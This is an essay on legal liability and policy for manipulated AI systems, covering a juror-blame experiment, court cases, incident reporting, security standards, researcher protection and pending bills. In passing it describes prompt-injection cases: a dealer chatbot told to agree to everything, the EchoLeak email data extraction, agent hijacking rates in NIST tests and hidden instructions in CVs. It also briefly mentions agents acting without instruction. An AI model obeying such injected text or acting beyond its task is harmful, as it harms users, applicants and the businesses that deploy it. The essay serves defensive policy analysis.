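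Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, has a special rule for claims under state anti-discrimination law over important decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced. Nguyen and colleagues report that it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. For example, if someone poisoned a CV screener so that it rejected women, a court might put 70 per cent of the fault on the developer for training on unchecked records and 30 per cent on the employer for ignoring the pattern. The developer would then owe $70,000 of a $100,000 award and the employer $30,000. The rule would not apply if the manipulation only leaked files or won one applicant an interview.

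### How jurors might divide the fault

In most US negligence trials, jurors decide how much each side was to blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign blame when an AI system is involved. They published their experimental plan in advance and recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person judged two of four stories: a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data.

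In the experiment, participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules for converting fault into payments, and a calculator showed them what each party would pay or receive.

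Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants assigned it some of the blame in 97 of 389 usable judgments. They did so in nearly 40 per cent of judgments about the manuscript and the deleted data, but in only about 16 per cent of those about the kidnapping and 10 per cent of those about the weight-loss plan.

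In 71 of those 97 judgments, participants later moved some of the system's blame to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the deployer. One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. With the AI system excluded, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

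The figure of 71 is based on the assumption that the deployer should take on all of the system's blame. A more neutral comparison scales up everyone's share in proportion, and by that measure extra blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent). Some of this may be chance, because every participant went through the same change and no comparison group answered the same question twice.

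The experiment also tested whether jurors would adjust the facts to get the result they wanted. Some rules have a sharp threshold. Under one, a victim who bears at least 50 per cent of the fault receives nothing. After learning this rule, one participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, which on a $100,000 loss would raise the compensation from nothing to $51,000. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who did not learn about it. No single rule had a statistically clear effect, though all four combined raised the share of outcomes favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points.

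Nguyen and colleagues conclude that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole award from either. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about manipulation. Participants could not assign fault to an attacker, and they decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and discuss it.

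### What courts have decided so far

In the best-known manipulation of a company's chatbot, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website in December 2023 told the chatbot to agree to everything and got it to "sell" a new Chevrolet for one dollar. The dealer did not supply the car, and the incident never led to a reported judgment. The dealer would probably have won in court, because the law in many countries does not let people enforce a deal they know the other side made by mistake.

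Singapore's highest court considered a similar problem with ordinary trading software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software and found no intention to exploit a mistake. Someone who writes a prompt injection does intend to exploit a mistake, so the same reasoning would count against them.

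*Patco Construction v People's United Bank* (2012) may be the closest case about an automated safeguard. Thieves used a small US company's login details to take more than $588,000 from its account, and the bank recovered less than half. The bank's risk-scoring software had flagged the payments as unusual, but nobody acted on the warnings. A federal appeals court found the bank's security commercially unreasonable. Because the failure was human, the case is more relevant to monitoring than to fooled models.

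Two cases from 2024 make it harder for a company to blame its software for harm. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and did not accept the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A US judge allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Neither case involved a third party who had set out to fool the system, so they do not show how much difference an attacker would make to liability.

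### Providers, deployers or both?

The main argument for making providers pay is that they can do the most to reduce the weakness. They choose the model and test it, and one improvement protects every customer. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California judge, Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Strict liability would also mean that victims don't have to prove what happened inside a model.

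Providers can reply that they don't control how customers use their products. A model that is safe enough to summarise articles may be dangerous when it has access to a bank account. Since nobody can prevent every prompt injection, strict liability would partly turn providers into insurers. Careful deployers would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones, and a single attack on a popular model could bankrupt a small provider.

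One reason to hold deployers liable is that they decide what a system can read and do, and whether a person checks it. They are also easier for victims to identify, since a rejected job applicant knows the employer but has probably never heard of the screening firm. Nguyen and colleagues compare an AI system to an employee, whose employer usually has to pay for mistakes made at work. If companies were liable for staff but not for AI, they would have a reason to replace people with software. The argument against deployer liability is that a deployer might have to pay for a weakness it had no way to find.

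Holding only the provider or only the deployer liable can leave worthwhile precautions undone. Suppose attacks cause $100,000 of harm a year to outsiders. The provider can halve this by spending $20,000 on better training, and the deployer can halve whatever remains by spending $10,000 on tighter permissions. If both act, they spend $30,000 and the harm falls to $25,000. If only one of them is liable, the other has no legal reason to spend its share. A deployer that was solely liable could offer to pay for the better training through the contract, but only if it could check that the provider had done the work.

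Shared liability gives both the provider and the deployer a reason to act, and the example supports it as long as each can take useful precautions that the other cannot. It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when one of them cannot pay. If a victim loses $500,000 and the provider, with 60 per cent of the fault, is bankrupt, proportionate liability leaves the victim with $200,000 from the deployer. Joint and several liability gives the victim the full $500,000, but the deployer then pays two and a half times its share. That favours the innocent victim, but it could discourage small organisations from using AI.

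Under the EU directive, the provider of a defective product must compensate the injured person in full, even if a careless deployer made the attack easier. Whether the provider can then recover anything from the deployer depends on national law. For most other losses, the victim must prove fault or a breach of contract. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal of a separate directive and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

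*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a European Parliament debate on the subject in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm in the same way as makers of other products. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a faulty AI model to an exploding phone charger and wanted a new law to also cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive would not normally cover those stages, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor into service. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems have yet to apply, and although the Act lets regulators fine companies, it gives people harmed by those companies no right to compensation.

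## What could governments change?

Under most of the rules described so far, an applicant who loses an interview to someone with a manipulated CV has no practical claim against anyone. Governments could try to prevent such losses instead of leaving them to the courts. Many of the current ideas go back to a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held in July 2022, two months before the term "prompt injection" was coined. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) sets out the recommendations supported by most participants, who came from industry, universities and government.

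### The 2023 recommendations and what followed

Musser and colleagues wanted organisations that use AI to share information about attacks, but found no trusted forum for doing so in confidence. By September 2022, the public AI Incident Database had tagged only four incidents as deliberate, and only one of those was clearly a malicious attack on a model. Several workshop participants thought AI weaknesses attracted so much attention that companies might prefer not to look for them.

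Companies now have more places to report attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a site for confidential reports, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a voluntary process for sharing information about AI incidents and weaknesses with the agency and its partners. Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reports that an industry group linked to NVIDIA announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August 2026.

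Security staff have also begun to use their existing tools for AI, as the workshop recommended. In 2022 Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model in the main US database of software weaknesses. In June 2025 Microsoft published an entry for EchoLeak, a weakness that let an outsider extract company data from the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant by sending an email.

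The workshop's second request was that US agencies explain how AI weaknesses fit into existing cybersecurity rules and give concrete guidance on minimum security. NIST has done much of this work, but a lot remains unfinished. Besides the control overlays described earlier, it is writing a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, including "securing AI system components". The profile was still a draft in August 2026, according to the publication page for Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026). In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed an update to its incident response guidelines as future work.

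The workshop advised leaving anti-hacking law unchanged. Much of the main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether someone got into a computer without permission, but an employer invites applicants to upload their CVs. Another part of the act forbids damaging a computer by sending it information, and its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data. A prosecutor might argue that a false score fits that definition, but a court might not agree.

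Musser and colleagues thought existing laws probably already covered malicious attacks and that a new offence could easily be too broad. The web study by Khodayari and colleagues supports them, since a law against misleading an AI system could criminalise many website operators who may only want to protect their text from data-collecting programs.

The last request was for public money. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code but "adding defenses can take hundreds". In 2024 NIST released Dioptra, free software for testing how attacks affect models. Musser and colleagues also wanted governments to provide test facilities and audits, which would help a buyer without engineers more than free software would.

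### Mandatory reporting of manipulation

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notification to an authority. Requiring companies to report incidents would address the lack of reliable figures on how often manipulation succeeds, since companies that report voluntarily may not be typical.

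Recent US guidance does not fill this gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A footnote excludes incidents caused primarily by manipulation, because an agent that obeys a prompt injection or a planted backdoor is following the attacker's instructions. According to NIST's *AI Incident Management*, the agency plans to handle attacks on AI through its ordinary cybersecurity guidance and to address misuse and malfunction separately.

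The distinction makes sense because the two problems need different remedies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) calls them "very different events". But a company may need weeks to learn which one it has had. A good reporting rule would let the company report first and determine the cause later.

The rule would also need a sensible threshold. The table applies the hireEZ figures to 1,000 employers that each receive 10,000 applications a year. It assumes that one hidden instruction in ten changes a score and that one in 1,000 makes the screener do something outside its task, such as send out files. Nobody has measured either rate.

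| Employers must report | Reports per year |
|---|---|
| Any text hidden on purpose | 90,000 |
| Any hidden instruction to the model | 7,000 |
| An instruction that changed a score | 700 |
| An instruction that made the screener act outside its task | 7 |

Reporting could be expensive. When CISA proposed reporting rules for critical infrastructure in 2024, it estimated that about 210,000 reports would cost a total of $2.6 billion over 11 years, or roughly $12,000 each. That includes the government's own costs and the time companies spend learning the rules. At that price, the first threshold in the table would cost more than $1 billion a year and the last less than $90,000. But the last threshold would miss every case in which the only victim was another applicant. Employers could instead report serious cases individually and send a yearly count of the rest, which would be much cheaper.

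Companies may also fear that a frank report will be used against them. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, can help prevent the next incident but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. One solution comes from US aviation, where pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use those reports to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats whether reports should go to a regulator as a central design question.

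Confidentiality would also keep an applicant who lost an interview from learning what happened. A government could protect the engineers' analysis while requiring the company to tell injured people the basic facts.

Companies in the United States may soon have less legal protection for sharing information about threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that exchange certain threat information, expires on 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business groups have asked Congress to renew it for ten years, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants limits on the agency CISA in return. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task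 Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), a White House task force met on 12 November to discuss attackers who use AI as a tool, and how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Companies in the EU may already have to report the same incident under several laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports. This would reduce the paperwork but would not by itself make an undeserved score reportable.

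### Minimum security requirements

Minimum requirements could help because employers bear only part of the harm from manipulation and struggle to tell a secure service from an insecure one. The EU takes this approach for high-risk systems. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It estimated the cost of human oversight to a deployer at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These figures predate ChatGPT and cover much more than security.

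A screening firm that sells one such system to 200 employers would spend at most €14,500 on compliance and verification, while its customers would together spend at least €1 million a year. A requirement that the provider can meet once for all its customers therefore costs less than one that every employer has to meet separately. The provider's cost would still be harder for a start-up with five customers to bear than for a large competitor.

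The more serious difficulty is deciding what to require. A vague rule is hard to enforce, and no provider could meet one that demanded complete protection. The UK faced a similar choice with smart household devices. In 2018 it published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines. According to techUK, the trade association for the UK technology industry, binding rules followed because too few companies complied with the code. The rules took effect in April 2024 and covered only three of the guidelines: no easily guessed default passwords, a contact for reporting security weaknesses, and a stated period of security updates.

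An inspector can check each of those without judging how secure the whole device is. Similar rules for AI might require a provider to disclose how its service performed against attackers who adapted to its defences, to store the text its model processed, and to accept reports of weaknesses from outsiders. A provider with poor results could still sell its service, but buyers would know about those results.

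### Public test facilities

A public laboratory could test a service once on behalf of everyone who might buy it. Musser and colleagues suggested starting with a few high-risk uses and modeling the tests on NIST's voluntary test of face recognition systems. Repeating the tests would also show whether products were becoming harder to attack.

NIST has already found weaknesses that standard tests missed. In January 2025 it reported on attempts to hijack agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 per cent. But the agents worked in a simulated environment, and buyers need to know how well the finished service resists attack with its filters and permissions in place. The EU has funded test facilities for AI in manufacturing, health care, farming and cities since 2023, at a cost of more than €220 million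 over five years, but testing resistance to attack is only a small part of what they offer.

A supplier might advertise a good result long after replacing the model that earned it, or train its service to pass the tests. The laboratory could reduce both problems by keeping its attacks secret, changing them often, and publishing the date and version with each result. It would still have too few staff to test every product. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Private assessors could cover more products, but those that depend on suppliers' fees have a reason to be lenient.

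### Legal protection for researchers

Outside researchers find weaknesses that companies miss or would rather not look for, but testing a live system can be a crime or a breach of its terms of use. Musser and colleagues note that many companies reduce this legal risk by publishing a programme that invites such tests. If a company has no programme, researchers who test its systems have to rely on the law for protection.

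Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for security research done in good faith. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Portugal went further in December 2025 by writing protection for researchers into its criminal law, on conditions that include promptly reporting any weakness they find and doing no more than the test requires. That month Dan Jarvis, the UK's security minister, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers.

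Criminals might claim to be researchers, and a careless test can hurt people. For example, someone who sends 50 doctored CVs to a real employer could keep an honest applicant from getting an interview. Conditions like Portugal's address much of this risk, and lawmakers could also require researchers to use test accounts where a company offers them.

Protecting researchers from prosecution would not stop AI companies from closing their accounts. In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking the companies to promise not to do this to researchers acting in good faith.

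It is less clear what researchers should do with their findings. In ordinary software, they usually keep a weakness secret until the company has fixed it. One workshop participant thought that weaknesses nobody can fix should stay secret for longer, because publishing them helps attackers. Another thought users should hear about them sooner, because there is no fix to wait for and users could protect themselves. The participants did not agree. For prompt injection the second view seems stronger, at least for the general weakness, because an employer that knows about it can limit what its screener is allowed to do. The same reasoning may not apply to publishing the exact wording of a working attack.

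### Liability protection for firms that meet a standard

A liability safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it has met a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has offered one to businesses sued over data breaches if they had followed a framework such as NIST's. It would not protect a company sued over a manipulated score if no data leaked. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company from state penalties for certain violations that it discovers itself, for example by attacking its own system in a test.

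Whether outsiders gain from a safe harbour depends on how much the standard reduces harm. Suppose attacks on a company's AI system cause outsiders $100,000 of harm a year, and they recover a quarter of that from the company. Following a good standard costs the company $20,000 and reduces the harm to $60,000. Without a safe harbour, the company would save only $10,000 in compensation by following the standard, so it would not follow it. With complete protection, it would save $25,000, so it would follow the standard.

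| | No safe harbour | Good standard | Weak standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | $100,000 | $60,000 | $95,000 |
| Compensation they receive | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Loss they bear | $75,000 | $60,000 | $95,000 |
| Company's total cost | $25,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The company saves the same amount whether the government picks a good standard or a weak one, so it has no reason to care which. Outsiders gain only if the standard is good, and they lose if it is weak. Even under the good standard, a person with a large loss would receive nothing. Connecticut's 2021 law on data breaches limits this problem by protecting companies only from punitive damages, the extra sum a court may add as punishment. A firm can meet some existing AI standards with a service that is easy to fool, so governments have good reason to avoid complete protection for now.

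### Purchasing power and the bills of autumn 2026

A government can change its own contracts faster than it can pass a law, and private buyers may benefit too, because suppliers often sell them the same product. The main drawback is the burden on small suppliers, which may stop bidding. Purchasing rules also don't affect products that no government buys, and officials can use them for other purposes, as the recent US requirements on ideological neutrality show. But US agencies already have testing rights, so a requirement to test for manipulation would be easy to add.

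The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the US House introduced in September 2026, would use purchasing in this way. According to Sabin, it would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including how to evaluate their security, verify what they do and keep tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The bill responds to agents that misbehaved without an attacker, but the same logs would also help to investigate a prompt injection.

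Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as reported in Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Any such law has to settle how to treat cases where an outsider hijacked the agent. Holding the operator criminally liable would be harsh if it had taken reasonable precautions, but fully excusing it would give it less reason to take any. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

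Another bill, described in Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), deals with rivals who copy a model by collecting its answers. None of the three bills is mainly about manipulation of deployed systems. Sabin also notes that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session. The European Parliament's October debate was about who should pay for harm from AI in general.

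### Binding rules or a voluntary code?

When the UK consulted on its code in 2024, 80 per cent of the 116 people and organisations that answered supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11 per cent opposed it, according to the science and technology department's *Government response on AI cyber security* (DSIT, 2025). Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make security requirements compulsory at once.

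DSIT cited this support when it declined to make the code binding. But respondents could only accept or reject the proposal, so the result does not show how many preferred a voluntary code to a binding one. Respondents were also self-selected, and many were trade bodies. DSIT was more clearly wrong when it wrote that a majority found the code detailed enough. Only 45 per cent had said so, while 32 per cent had said it was not. DSIT left the code as general as before to avoid being prescriptive, and commissioned a separate guide.

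Most of the members who contributed to the response by techUK (2024) saw no need for a new national code on AI security, even a voluntary one. The association also asked the government to explain when it might turn the code into law, since this had happened with smart devices. That change took five and a half years. At the same pace, parts of the AI code would become binding in mid-2030.

Voluntary rules have so far been quicker to produce. ETSI adopted its standard 11 months after the UK published its code, while the European standard for the AI Act's cybersecurity rules is still a draft more than a year and a half after the Commission's original deadline. Voluntary rules can also be more demanding, because a company that cannot comply is free to ignore them.

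That is also its main weakness. In the UK survey of late 2025, most businesses that used or were considering AI had no security practices for it. The code had existed for less than a year, so this does not show that it failed. But the companies least interested in security are the least likely to follow voluntary advice, and honest job applicants cannot choose which screening service an employer uses. The case for binding rules is therefore stronger where the harm falls on outsiders than where a company mainly risks its own money.

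### Is existing law enough?

Musser and colleagues preferred to extend cybersecurity law to AI instead of regulating AI security separately. Attacks on AI often accompany ordinary break-ins, and separate rules could leave a company with two overlapping sets of duties. The workshop's participants also thought it was too early for a comprehensive law on liability. In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for the free-market US think tank R Street Institute, Fatima likewise wants policymakers to provide frameworks and resources and warns that too much caution would hold back innovation.

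The same workshop report gives a good argument against relying on existing law, at least in the United States. Most US companies have no clear legal duty to secure their systems, and courts almost never rule on whether a company's security was good enough. Applying that law to AI would leave the same gaps. EU law is stronger, but it covers leaked files better than false scores.

AI-specific rules can become outdated. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before anyone had used the term "prompt injection", and the final 2024 text does not include it. Voluntary documents have the same problem. ETSI's 13 principles also omit the term. Participants at a NIST workshop asked how stable NIST's AI profile would be over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"*).

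The list of attacks in Article 15 has become outdated faster than its general duty. Lawmakers can write a general duty into law and leave the list to a technical standard that experts update. But this can cause delays, and late standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The UK avoided that delay with smart devices by choosing three duties simple enough to write into the regulations themselves.
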